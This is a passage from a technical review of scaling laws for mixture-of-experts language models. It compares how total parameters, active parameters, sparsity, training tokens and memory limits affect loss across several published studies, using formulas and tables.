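| 5% | 167 billion | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| 2% | 417 billion | 2.94 | 2.43 |

On a fixed amount of training text, this model gets steadily worse as it becomes sparser. On a fixed compute budget, sparsity helps until about 7% of the experts are in use. Below that, having fewer active parameters hurts the model more than the extra text helps it. The best proportion falls to about 2% if the model has 8 billion total parameters instead of 2 billion, and rises to about 22% if the model stays at 2 billion and the budget is ten times larger. The optimum shifts in the same two directions in the fitted surfaces.

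The gain is larger when the total size can vary. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the formula's best dense model has about 0.64 billion parameters, trains on 26 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.59. With 5% of experts in use, the best model has 7.3 billion total parameters, of which 0.37 billion are active. It trains on 46 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.32.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not precise predictions. The formula accounts for 99% of the variation in loss among the models used to fit it, but only 68% among the held-out test models, which had 98% sparsity. It is therefore least reliable for very sparse models, where deciding how much further to increase sparsity matters most.

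The formula also differs from the surfaces for small models. For a model with 500 million parameters at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the formula gives an optimum of about 22% of experts in use, whereas on the surfaces a dense model is best at most budgets. The team fitted the formula to compute-optimal models, so it may be less accurate for models of other sizes.

The main trends have held up better than the constants. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, refitted the formula to their own models and found that total size, active size and loss changed in the same ways as sparsity rose. In their extended version of the formula, λ was positive, so sparsity has no direct benefit, and its advantage at fixed compute comes from using less compute per token and having a larger total size.

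### Total and active parameters as predictors of loss

In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) combined nine expert configurations, from 2 of 32 experts active to 16 of 256, with seven combinations of width and depth. They trained every model on 9 billion tokens, then used regression to test how well different variables, including total and active parameter counts, explained the logarithm of the loss.

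| Variables (all as logarithms) | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 64.1% |
| Total parameters | 92.6% |
| Active parameters, experts stored per expert used | 94.4% |
| Total and active parameters | 97.9% |
| Total parameters, experts stored per expert used | 98.3% |
| Total parameters, number of experts, number active | 98.5% |
| Total and active parameters, and their product | 98.8% |

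Total parameters are clearly the best single predictor of loss here, but part of their lead comes from the choice of models. For a given width and depth, changing the expert configuration altered total parameters by up to a factor of seven, but active parameters by less than a factor of three. A variable that changes more can explain more of the differences in loss. Active parameters would probably have explained more if the researchers had varied the number of active experts over a wider range.

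The regression also cannot separate the effect of the activation ratio from that of the active parameter count. Adding either one to a formula that already includes total parameters gives almost the same fit, 98.3% or 97.9%, because the total and one of them nearly determine the other. A formula with total parameters, active parameters and their product fits best, but Liew and colleagues rejected it because its variables are so strongly correlated that their separate effects are hard to estimate.

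They preferred a formula with the number of experts E and the number active K:

L ∝ N^−0.052 × E^0.023 × K^−0.018

Raising the pool from 32 to 256 experts, with the rest of the model unchanged, increases N about sevenfold. The formula then gives a loss about 5% lower, although computation per token hardly changes. Raising the number of active experts from 2 to 16 in a pool of 256 lowers loss less, by just under 4%, and needs far more computation because it almost triples the active parameters.

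From this formula the researchers derived a rule for a developer with a limit on memory and a limit on computation per token:

1. For each candidate number of experts, make the model as wide and deep as memory allows.
2. Activate as many experts per token as the computation limit allows.
3. Choose the candidate with the lowest predicted loss.

The rule is to maximize total parameters, use as many experts per token as possible and keep the pool of experts no larger than necessary. Under the limits that apply to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B model, the procedure gives 7 active experts out of 128, while the actual model uses 8.

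Liew and colleagues favor a small pool of experts, while Tian and colleagues found that more experts always helped. In Tian and colleagues' sweep, new experts increased the total size. Liew and colleagues compare models with the same total size, so a larger pool leaves less room for everything else. Under their counting formula, about 10% of a model's parameters are active when it uses 8 of 128 experts, but only 8.2% when it uses 16 of 256 with the same total, because the attention layers have to shrink. The penalty for more experts is therefore at least partly a penalty for fewer active parameters.

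To test the rule, the team trained these two configurations at several sizes on 9 to 50 billion tokens. The 128-expert configuration had the lower loss throughout. The formula predicts a difference of only about 0.35%, and in related experiments changing the random seed could move the loss by about 0.4%. The consistent ordering is some evidence for the rule, but the effect is too small to matter much.

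A more important limit is that every model in the main regression was trained on the same 9 billion tokens. Models with more active parameters therefore used more compute, which makes it more striking that active parameters explained less of the variation than total parameters did. But the regression cannot show how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between active parameters and training tokens, because it held the number of tokens constant.

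### A formula with separate terms for each count

Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, included total parameters, active parameters and tokens in one formula. Of their 446 experiments, they used 268 to fit it and 88 to check it. The other 90 were small runs on the number of active experts. With K for the number of active experts and s for the fraction of those that are shared, the formula is

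L = M × (1/N^α + k/Na^α + h × Na/N) + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/Na^α + ε

where M = eK + f/K + ms² + ns. The factor M depends only on how the active experts are arranged. It is lowest when K is about 7 and s about 0.31, and inserting those values with the other fitted constants simplifies the formula to

L ≈ 1.82 + 39.7/N^0.238 + 31.1/Na^0.238 + 0.073 × Na/N + 27,129/D^0.469

The formula now has separate terms for total and active parameters, with the same exponent and similar coefficients. Both counts improved the predictions. On the validation models, a formula with only total parameters and tokens predicted loss with an average error of 0.018. Adding active parameters reduced the error to 0.0125, and adding the two variables for the arrangement of experts reduced it to 0.0059.

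For a model with 9 billion total parameters and 0.5 billion active ones, trained on 50 billion tokens (close to one of the team's validation models), doubling the total parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.028. Doubling the active parameters lowers it more, by 0.036, but also doubles the training compute. To stay within the original budget, the number of tokens has to be halved, and the loss then rises by 0.063. Increasing total parameters is therefore the better choice at a fixed budget in this example, because it requires no additional FLOPs.

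The term 0.073 × Na/N rises with the active share, so there is a best active share for a given total size and number of tokens. This best share falls as models grow, from 43% at 21 billion total parameters to 27% at 235 billion and 20% at one trillion. The formula of Abnar and colleagues behaves similarly when extended to large models. At 100 billion total parameters and a fixed number of tokens, its best proportion of active experts is about 25%, while the Tencent formula gives a best active share of 32%.

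In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, using more of a model's parameters on the same text could make it worse because of how they varied the active share. They kept the number of active experts constant and made each expert wider, while reducing the number of experts to keep the total size the same. In one series of models with 2.4 billion parameters, the width of an expert rose from 112 to 1,344 and the number of routed experts fell from 260 to 18. With 16 of those 18 experts in use, the router could leave out only two. They note that loss generally falls if a designer raises the number of active parameters by using more experts instead. Their optimal active share therefore partly reflects a limit on how few and how large the experts should be.

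These best shares also don't account for the amount of computation required. To include it, Zhao and colleagues raised the active share one percentage point at a time and stopped when a step improved the loss by less than 0.005. This gave shares of 5% to 9%. A threshold of 0.001 gave shares of 11% to 22%, so the recommendation depends heavily on the threshold the researchers chose. It also relies on a long extrapolation, since their largest models had 9 billion total parameters.

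Fixing the training budget is a more principled way to account for compute, and Zhao and colleagues derive the condition for the best active share under a fixed budget in an appendix. For the model with 9 billion total parameters, the best active share is about 50% when the number of tokens is fixed. With a fixed budget of 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, it is about 2%, or 190 million active parameters trained on 130 billion tokens. At ten times that budget, it rises to between 8% and 9%. The 2% figure is below the shares that most of the experiments covered, but the trend matches Apple's finding that a larger budget favors a denser model at a fixed total size.

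This largely removes the conflict with the Ling team. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can be too sparse when its total size and training text are fixed, so that more sparsity means less computation. When computation per token is fixed instead, as in the Ling team's sweep, the Tencent formula also gives a lower loss for every increase in total parameters, however sparse the model becomes.

### What "main driver" can mean

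In the formula of Abnar and colleagues, a model's efficiency depends on its total size as well as its activation ratio. With 5% of experts active and a compute budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, a model with 2 billion total parameters reaches a loss of 2.38, while one with 7.3 billion reaches 2.32. The activation ratio therefore predicts the benefit of sparsity only if the model's total size is also suitable.

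Total parameters are also not enough on their own. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained more than 670 MoE models with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Every model activated 8 of 288 routed experts plus one shared expert, so the activation ratio stayed at 3.1%. The researchers varied the ratio of total to active parameters from 12 to 30 by changing how parameters were split between the experts and the attention and dense layers.

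Wan and colleagues found that, at every budget, the loss barely changed between 18 and 25 total parameters per active one. For a given active count, going from 18 to 25 increases total size by 39%. The formula from Liew and colleagues would give a 1.7% lower loss for that increase.

As the ratio of total to active parameters rose from 18 to 25 in this experiment, the experts' share of the active parameters rose from about 55% to 77%, leaving less for attention and the dense layers. That loss probably offset the benefit of the larger total. The experiment shows that storing more parameters helps only if the rest of the model stays large enough, not that total size is unimportant. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the exact range may be different for other numbers of experts.

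The case for total parameters is therefore strongest when training FLOPs are fixed and memory is plentiful. A developer in that position can add experts without training on fewer tokens, whereas each additional active parameter reduces the number of tokens the budget allows. Adding experts while holding active parameters constant also lowers the activation ratio, and the evidence from Apple, Tencent and the Ling team supports doing so.

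The claim is compatible with the Tencent formula, in which an active parameter lowers the loss far more than a stored one. In the 9-billion-parameter example, doubling the active count by adding 0.5 billion active parameters lowers the loss more than adding 9 billion stored ones. The claim does not hold when the total size is fixed, because a lower activation ratio then only reduces computation, and whether that helps depends on how much the model gains from the additional text it can train on with the savings.

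## The case that the advantage shrinks as models grow

Clark and colleagues published the first scaling law to treat parameters and computation as separate quantities. They found that adding experts lowers the loss of a large model less than that of a small one. If that trend continued, dense models would eventually catch up. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, and later researchers attribute the shrinking benefit to this rather than to model size.

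### The 2022 experiments

The team trained dense baselines at six sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and MoE versions of each with 2 to 512 experts, for a total of 168 models. Experts replaced every other feed-forward layer, and each token used one expert per layer. The largest models had about 200 billion parameters in total. The team trained every model on 130 billion tokens.

Clark and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the expert:

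- S-BASE uses a learned router, then reassigns tokens so that each expert gets about the same number.
- RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning. The reward is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.
- HASH learns nothing. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts, and the remainder picks the expert.

All three routing methods beat the dense baseline at every size, and S-BASE did best. The benefit of adding experts shrank with model size under all three. With S-BASE, doubling the number of experts lowered the loss by about 2.4% at 15 million active parameters and by 1.3% at 1.3 billion. Clark and colleagues also point to a comparison by Artetxe and colleagues (2021), in which the gap between a 512-expert model and its dense equivalent narrowed as the models grew.

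They described the results with this law, in which N means active parameters, not total, and the logarithms have base 10:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

The slope of the loss with respect to Ê, an adjusted number of experts, is b + c log N, where N is model size. Since b is negative, more experts lower the loss. But c was positive for all three routing methods, so the slope flattens as N grows. A simpler law without the c term was off by more than 0.2 on some losses, mostly because it predicted too low a loss for large models with many experts.

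The adjustment keeps Ê between two limits:

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)^−1) + 1/E_max

Ê equals E_start with one expert and approaches E_max as E grows. For S-BASE the limits are 1.85 and 314, so 64 experts count as 54 and 512 experts count as only 195. The lower limit allows for fixed overhead from routing, such as interference from the load-balancing penalty, which matters most when there are few experts. The upper limit reflects the smaller gains the team saw at 256 and 512 experts. Wan and colleagues cite another 2022 study, by Zoph and colleagues, which found that the benefit dropped sharply above 256 experts.

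Clark and colleagues also rewrote the law in terms of computation per token and total parameters. In that form, nearly the same curve fitted models that used one, two or four experts per token. The number of experts therefore seems to matter mainly because it changes those two quantities.

### The effective parameter count

To express the benefit of routing as a model size, Clark and colleagues defined the effective parameter count: the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. Setting the loss of a dense model of size N̄ equal to the loss of an MoE model gives

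N̄ = N^(α(Ê)/α(E_start)) × (Ê/E_start)^(b/α(E_start)), where α(x) = a + c log x

The published S-BASE coefficients are a = −0.082, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009. For a model with one billion active parameters and 64 experts, Ê is 53.8, α(Ê) is −0.0664 and α(E_start) is −0.0796. The result is

N̄ = (10⁹)^0.834 × 29.1^1.357 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁹

The model uses as much computation as a one-billion-parameter dense model but performs like one with 3.1 billion. It stores roughly 22 billion parameters. With 512 experts, its effective parameter count rises to 4.9 billion, and adding more experts could not raise it above 5.7 billion.

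The table repeats the calculation for 64 experts at other sizes. The last column is the study's 130 billion tokens divided by the active parameters. Only the first two rows are within the range of sizes the team tested.

| Active parameters | Equivalent dense model | Ratio | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 460 million | 4.6 | 1,300 |
| 1 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 | 130 |
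| 10 billion | 21 billion | 2.1 | 13 |
| 100 billion | 146 billion | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.0 | 0.13 |

Routing stops helping where b + c log N reaches zero. Clark and colleagues put this cutoff at 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH. Because Ê has an upper limit, the law also implies that no MoE model below the cutoff can match a dense model above it.

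They still recommended routing for any model up to 1.3 billion active parameters, preferably with 64 or 128 experts, and stressed that it should keep helping beyond 900 billion. They did not present the shrinking advantage as a case against MoE models.

They also warned against trusting the exact cutoffs, which hold only for 130 billion training tokens and which they expected to rise with more. The cutoffs are also extremely sensitive to small errors in b and c. Even rounding the coefficients to three decimal places, as they are printed, changes the cutoffs to 1 trillion, 32 billion and 215 billion.

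The team had one result from beyond the main sweep, for an RL-R model with 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts. Its training settings differed somewhat from those in the sweep, so it is not a precise test of the law. But it clearly beat a dense model of the same size, which makes a cutoff just above 7 billion unlikely.

The effective count also depends on what the model has to predict. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts had an effective count of 370 million on the team's validation text. The count was 284 million on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 535 million on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text.

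### The dispute over the fixed token count

In these experiments, larger models always had fewer training tokens per active parameter, from about 8,000 for the smallest to about 100 for the largest. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 was best for a dense model. At the S-BASE cutoff the figure would be 0.14, and no developer would train a model that large on so little text.

Krajewski and colleagues made this objection in 2024, arguing that MoE models need longer training to become competitive. If model size grows while the amount of training text stays fixed, they argued, both kinds of model end up badly undertrained and the dense one performs better. When they chose the model size and number of tokens to suit each compute budget, the MoE advantage grew with scale. Tian and colleagues gave the same explanation a year later. For a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, their allocation formulas give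 an optimum of 34 billion tokens for an MoE model with 4 of 64 routed experts active, compared with 22 billion for a dense model.

Direct tests of training length support the objection. Clark and colleagues trained some of their 15-million-parameter HASH models on four times as much text, about half a trillion tokens. The dense model's loss fell by 0.05 and the 512-expert model's by 0.07. The 0.02 difference only equals their threshold for a meaningful result, so this is weak evidence. Li and colleagues found a clearer effect. Their smallest MoE models did worse than dense ones on short runs but better when both trained on 5 to 20 times as much text.

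Undertraining explains the distant cutoffs better than it explains the decline Clark and colleagues measured. Even the largest models in their 2022 sweep were trained on five times as many tokens per active parameter as the recommended number under the dense rule. At their training budget of about 10²¹ FLOPs, the formulas from Tian and colleagues give an optimum of about 105 billion tokens for the 4-of-64 design, less than the 130 billion Clark and colleagues used. Models with 512 experts may well need more, but many of the runs that showed a shrinking benefit were not undertrained by either standard.

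The formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted does not quite support their explanation either. The part of the loss due to limited text is 30.8/D^0.147 for their MoE models and 26.7/D^0.127 for dense ones, where D is the number of training tokens. The MoE term is smaller beyond about 1,300 tokens, so this part of the loss does not explain why a dense model would win at 130 billion.

The learning rate may also have played a part. Clark and colleagues used one schedule for every model. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* that the best learning rate falls as model size or the number of experts increases. By their rule, a 32-expert model needs a learning rate 2.4 times lower than that of a dense model with the same active size. Nobody has shown how much using one schedule affected the 2022 results.

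### One law for both findings

Ludziejewski and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Krajewski's, varied active parameters, tokens and the number of experts together. They trained more than 280 models, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. They kept the saturating adjustment from 2022 but let the number of experts change both the size exponent and the data exponent. For dense models the fitted law reduces to

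L = 30.4/Na^0.182 + 54.0/D^0.197 + 1.36

and for models with 32 experts to

L = 16.5/Na^0.156 + 234.7/D^0.265 + 1.36

With more experts, the size exponent gets smaller, so loss falls more slowly as the number of active parameters grows. Clark and colleagues had measured the same effect in their S-BASE models, where the exponent on active size fell from 0.077 with 4 experts to 0.066 with 64 and 0.060 with 512. The data exponent gets larger with more experts, so an MoE model gains more from additional text. Clark and colleagues could not observe this because they did not vary the amount of text in their main sweep.

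Under the joint law, the benefit also shrinks as models grow if training data is fixed at 130 billion tokens. Using 32 experts lowers the loss by 0.22 at 100 million active parameters, 0.14 at 1 billion and 0.09 at 10 billion. The benefit in effective parameters barely changes, however, with the equivalent dense model 3.5, 3.2 and 3.4 times larger at those sizes. Dense models also gain little from extra size when text is limited, so a smaller reduction in loss still corresponds to about the same multiple of size.

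For 32 experts, the 2022 law gives ratios of 3.5, 2.6 and 1.9 at the same three sizes. It treats dense loss as a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with no minimum and no separate term for limited training text, so a smaller gap in loss always means a smaller ratio. The comparison is rough because Ludziejewski and colleagues put experts in every layer, while Clark and colleagues put them in every other layer. The disagreement at 10 billion parameters is also outside the range of both studies' data.

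When training tokens grow with the compute budget C, the better data exponent of mixture-of-experts models slightly outweighs their worse size exponent. The reducible loss falls as C^−0.094 for dense models and C^−0.098 for models with 32 experts. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the 32-expert model needs about 2.9 times less compute than a dense one to reach the same loss, and this factor grows by about 9% with each tenfold increase in the budget.

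Tian and colleagues found faster growth, about 26% per tenfold increase in compute at an activation ratio of 3.1%. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity lowered loss at about the same rate at every budget they tested. That also implies a growing compute advantage, because a dense model's loss falls more slowly at large budgets, so it needs a larger increase in compute to get the same improvement. But their budgets spanned only a factor of 33, too little to rule out a slow decline.

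### The theoretical case for a constant advantage

A third possibility is that the advantage neither shrinks nor grows. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper limit on a model's error in which extra experts affect the constants but not the exponents. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the limit is

error ≤ Na^(−2β/d) + Na/n + T × ℓ × k × log(eM/k)/n

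Here n is the number of training examples, β measures the smoothness of the function to be learned, and d is the number of dimensions the data vary in, which can be far lower than the length of the vectors. The model has T layers with M experts each, uses k of those M experts per token, and takes sequences of length ℓ.

The first term is the error from limited active capacity, and the second is the error from fitting that capacity to limited data. Both are the same as for a dense network of Na parameters. The third term is the error from having to learn which experts to use. It depends on the number of possible patterns of expert choices, but only through the logarithm of that number. Going from 64 to 512 experts with 8 active raises the third term by 68% and leaves the other two unchanged.

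If compute C is proportional to n × Na, and is split optimally between data and active parameters, the error falls as C^(−β/(β+d)), as in the dense theory. On a logarithmic plot, the dense and MoE curves would be parallel, and the MoE model would save the same fraction of compute at every scale.

The formula that Zhao and colleagues fitted to real models has a similar property. Its terms for total and active parameters have the same exponent, 0.238, so at a fixed active share they shrink in proportion as the model grows. If the formula is extended to dense models without its small term for the active share, a model with 5% of its parameters active should perform like a dense model about four times its active size, at any scale.

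The theory is weaker evidence than its exact exponents make it seem. It gives only an upper bound on error, and error could fall faster than the bound does, so the advantage could still grow. Adding experts only raises the bound's third term, so the bound gives no reason to use more of them. A separate theorem in the paper does allow error to fall as experts are added, but that part of the bound is the tighter one only when a layer has more experts than the model has active parameters.

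Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own experiments only partly match the theory. When models stored up to 8 experts for each one used, loss rose with the routing term, as the theory suggests. Above that ratio, the trend reversed. With 4 experts active, going from 16 to 64 experts cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. The paper attributes this to experts specializing, which a worst-case analysis leaves out. Most recent MoE models store more than 8 experts for each one they use. The experiments were also tiny, with at most 800,000 tokens in the data-scaling runs, and the theory assumes squared error instead of the loss that language models use.

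### What would settle the question

The accounts' predictions differ most clearly when each model is trained on the best number of tokens for its compute budget. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOPs, the compute advantage of a model using about 3% of its experts should grow by about 60% under the Ling team's law and by about 20% under the joint law. It should stay the same if only the constants change, and fall if size itself weakens routing, as a literal reading of the 2022 law suggests.

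A suitable experiment would train dense and MoE models at several budgets across that range, keep the activation ratio and expert size fixed, and tune the learning rate and number of tokens separately for each model. It could easily distinguish the Ling team's law from a constant advantage. Distinguishing the joint law from a constant advantage would be harder, because a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the estimated advantage by about 11%. It would probably require budgets spanning four orders of magnitude, over which the joint law predicts that the advantage grows by about 40%.

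A second set of runs could test the objection to the 2022 study by repeating its sweep over model sizes and expert counts at several token counts. If the fixed amount of training text caused the decline, the fitted cutoff should rise steadily as that amount grows. Clark and colleagues trained for longer only at their smallest model size, so they could not check this.

The evidence so far favors a stable or growing advantage for models trained on enough text. Ling-mini-beta, with 0.85 billion active parameters, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters after a trillion training tokens. Under the 2022 law, a model with that many active parameters could match a dense model of at most about 5.1 billion, however many experts it had. However, Ling-mini-beta has smaller experts and more MoE layers than the models used to fit that law. No published study has compared matched dense and MoE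 models near the predicted cutoffs, the lowest of which is 83 billion active parameters.

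## The case that memory or data is the real limit

An MoE model can usually store many times as many parameters as a dense model that uses the same amount of computation, and at a fixed training budget it is often trained on more text as well. A developer needs spare GPU memory to benefit from the extra parameters and more good text to benefit from the extra training. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) points out that MoE models are less suitable for phones and single GPUs because every expert must be held in memory. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of AI progress, predicts that the supply of natural text will run out around 2029.

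The most direct way to test this objection is to compare an MoE model and a dense model with the same total size, trained with the same compute on the same text. MoE models still perform better in many of these comparisons, but by a much smaller margin, which disappears if training is long enough for the size of the model.

### What compute-optimal MoE models cost in memory

Ludziejewski and colleagues designed their joint law to answer the memory question. For any number of experts, it gives the loss as

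L = 35.91 × Ê^−0.2285 × Na^(−0.1889 + 0.0098 ln Ê) + 35.98 × Ê^0.5529 × D^(−0.1775 − 0.0259 ln Ê) + 1.3637

Ê is the adjusted number of experts from the 2022 law. After refitting, it ranges from 2.07 for a dense model to 29.7 for a model with 32 experts. MoE models gain more from additional text than dense models do, so the best MoE model for a given budget has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens than the best dense model.

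The table shows the published optimum for a budget of 10²² FLOPs. The last three columns follow from the paper's parameter formula and fitted constants, assuming two bytes per parameter.

| Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Total parameters | Memory for weights | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 19 billion | 38 GB | 2.16 |
| 2 | 17.4 billion | 96 billion | 29 billion | 58 GB | 2.14 |
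| 4 | 15.8 billion | 105.4 billion | 48 billion | 95 GB | 2.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 82 billion | 164 GB | 2.11 |
| 16 | 13.2 billion | 126.5 billion | 146 billion | 292 GB | 2.09 |
| 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 266 billion | 531 GB | 2.07 |

Going from a dense model to 32 experts gives about the same improvement as using 3.5 times as much compute. But it takes 14 times as much memory and 55% more text, so memory or data is the real limit in this comparison.

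The dense model in the first row is also larger than it needs to be. It trains on fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, while the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues is 20. Under that rule, a developer would train a model with 9.1 billion parameters on 183 billion tokens. By the joint law's constants, this would halve the memory and raise the loss by less than 0.01, so the comparison at equal memory is less favorable to MoE models than it appears in the table.

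### The best number of experts for a given memory

Ludziejewski and colleagues then put a limit on memory and looked for the number of experts with the lowest predicted loss. They counted both the weights and the key-value cache toward this limit. The cache stores what the attention layers have computed for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute it. The limits in their table correspond to a high-end gaming GPU, a single H100 data-center GPU and a server with eight H100s, each with 16,000 tokens in the cache.

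| Training budget (FLOPs) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

At a given memory limit, the best number of experts falls as the training budget grows. Abnar and colleagues found the same trend at a fixed total parameter count, probably because a model that already has plenty of training text gains more from activating extra parameters.

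The trend matters more than the exact numbers, because the best number of experts is often nearly tied with neighboring choices. With 24 GB and 10²³ FLOPs, the dense model's predicted loss is 0.003 lower than a two-expert model's and 0.013 lower than a four-expert model's. The law's typical error on held-out runs was 0.004, so the 0.003 gap is too small to rank the dense and two-expert models reliably.

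The entries in the lower left of the table also extrapolate far beyond the study's training runs. The dense model for 24 GB and 10²³ FLOPs would have about 6.8 billion parameters and train on 2.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 360 per parameter. The longest runs in the study used about 73 tokens per active parameter, and the team reports that the law fits less well for some heavily overtrained models.

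### The test with 1.1 billion parameters

The prediction that an MoE model could beat a dense one of the same total size went against common opinion, so the team tested it on three models, each with about 1.1 billion total parameters. One was dense, one had two experts and 709 million active parameters, and one had four experts and 426 million. With the same compute, the models with fewer active parameters could be trained on more tokens. For example, a budget that trained the dense model on 12 billion tokens was enough to train the two-expert model on 18.7 billion and the four-expert model on 31 billion.

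The MoE models reached a lower loss, even when the dense model had trained on more than its compute-optimal number of tokens. The advantage was probably small. With the compute needed to train the dense model on 8 billion tokens, the fitted law gives losses of 2.67 for the dense model, 2.65 for two experts and 2.64 for four.

Under the same law, the dense model catches up with the two-expert model at about 64 billion training tokens, or 58 per parameter, and is ahead after that. The law therefore favors a dense model for developers who train small models for longer than this, whenever memory fixes the total size.

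As a rule of thumb, the team suggests that an MoE model with up to 8 experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if its number of training tokens is multiplied by its number of experts. For example, a 1.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on 8 billion tokens should lose to a two-expert model of the same total size trained on 16 billion, or a four-expert model trained on 32 billion. The rule is deliberately cautious, but the two-expert model would use 28% more compute than the dense one, and the four-expert model 55% more. The team stopped at 8 experts because it did not trust its predictions for models trained on very large amounts of text.

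The case for MoE models is stronger at inference. The two-expert model needs 36% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model, and the four-expert model needs 61% fewer. Both are narrower and have fewer layers, so their key-value caches are smaller. The four-expert model needs less than half as much cache per token as the dense model, which leaves memory for longer texts or more users at once. Designs that already shrink the cache by sharing keys and values between attention heads would gain less from the smaller width and depth.

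The law covers only a simple kind of MoE model, with one full-sized expert per token and at most 32 experts. The team expects smaller experts to make MoE models more efficient, which would strengthen the case for using them. The law also assumes that a developer can always find more text.

### Memory on small devices

MoE models can be the better choice even on phones and laptops, where the memory objection should be strongest. *MobileMoE* (2026) fits a scaling law for such devices and finds that, at any fixed memory above 0.25 GB, MoE models reach a lower loss than dense ones. It recommends a design with 8 experts and under a billion active parameters, and treats about 5 GB as the practical memory limit.

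A developer may accept a larger model if it runs faster, so fixed memory is not the only comparison that matters to users. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared OLMoE, an open model with about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters active, with the dense Gemma-2-2B. On an M2 computer, OLMoE generated 114.5 tokens per second and Gemma generated 59.9. On a Jetson, a small board for embedded use, the speeds were 22.9 and 15.4. However, OLMoE's file was about 2.5 times as large (4.21 GB compared with 1.71 GB). OLMoE was also slower on both devices than Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest dense model in the test.

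A developer can also use an MoE model only for training and release a dense one. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* cut Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with about 30 billion total parameters, down to a dense model with 3 billion and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. After about 4 billion tokens, the best version scored 6.3 percentage points higher than a model of the same size made from a dense model with about 30 billion parameters. The developer still needs enough memory to train the MoE model, but the memory of users' devices need not determine which kind of model to train.

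### Dense and MoE models of the same total size

Li, Lo and colleagues, at the Chinese company StepFun and several universities, ran the largest test of models with equal total size. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, not counting the vocabulary tables. They first tuned the architecture, settling on one dense layer followed by MoE layers with shared experts, and then varied the share of active parameters from about 9% to 58%. Because each series had a fixed compute budget, they trained models with a smaller active share on more text.

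They measured quality in bits per character, a form of loss per character instead of per token, where lower is better. The table compares the best MoE model at each size, with 19% to 20% of its parameters active, to a dense model with the same total size and compute. In the last column, the MoE model had only about as much text as the dense model and was trained on it for nearly five passes.

| Total parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Dense | MoE, all text new | MoE, text reused |
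|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.4921 | 0.4857 | not tested |
| 3.3 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.4833 | not tabulated | 0.4757 |
| 6.5 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 0.4736 | 0.4543 | 0.4590 |

At 2 billion parameters, MoE models beat the dense model when their active share was between about 15% and 48%. Below that range they did worse, despite being trained on far more text. For example, the model with a 9% active share was trained on 541 billion tokens but had only 188 million active parameters, and it scored 0.5048.

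Li, Lo and colleagues also trained dense models with more compute, so the MoE advantage can be expressed as a compute saving. At 2 billion parameters, the dense model would need about 1.4 times as much compute to match the best MoE model. At 6.5 billion, it would need roughly 2.4 times as much, or 1.9 times if the MoE model reuses text. These savings are much smaller than the sevenfold saving Tian and colleagues predicted for models with unlimited memory.

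The larger figure overstates the MoE model's advantage. The 6.5-billion-parameter dense model was trained on only 10.5 tokens per parameter, although the paper gives 20 as the minimum for adequate training and says its dense baselines met it. With almost the same compute, the team's 3.3-billion-parameter dense model scored 0.4684, better than the larger one. A developer with room for 6.5 billion parameters would therefore do better to train the smaller dense model at this budget. The best MoE model still clearly beats that smaller model. It also beats a 6.5-billion-parameter dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with nearly twice the compute, which scored 0.4594.

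The result at 2 billion parameters is less certain. For the same number of tokens, the MoE models used twice the learning rate of the dense ones, even though the team's rule for setting it depends only on total size and tokens. At 6.5 billion parameters, the learning rates matched. The difference of 0.0064 may also be not much larger than the noise. In some of the team's later runs, MoE models trained twice on half as much text scored up to 0.0033 better than models trained on all new text. More varied text should not make a model worse, so differences of that size are probably due to chance or to the choice of text.

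The MoE models do better because they train on more text. When dense and MoE models with 6.5 billion parameters each trained for one pass over the same 130 billion tokens, the dense model scored 0.4594 and the MoE model, with 20% of its parameters active, scored 0.4703. The MoE model used about a fifth of the compute, so matching the dense model's compute took 4.6 times as much text.

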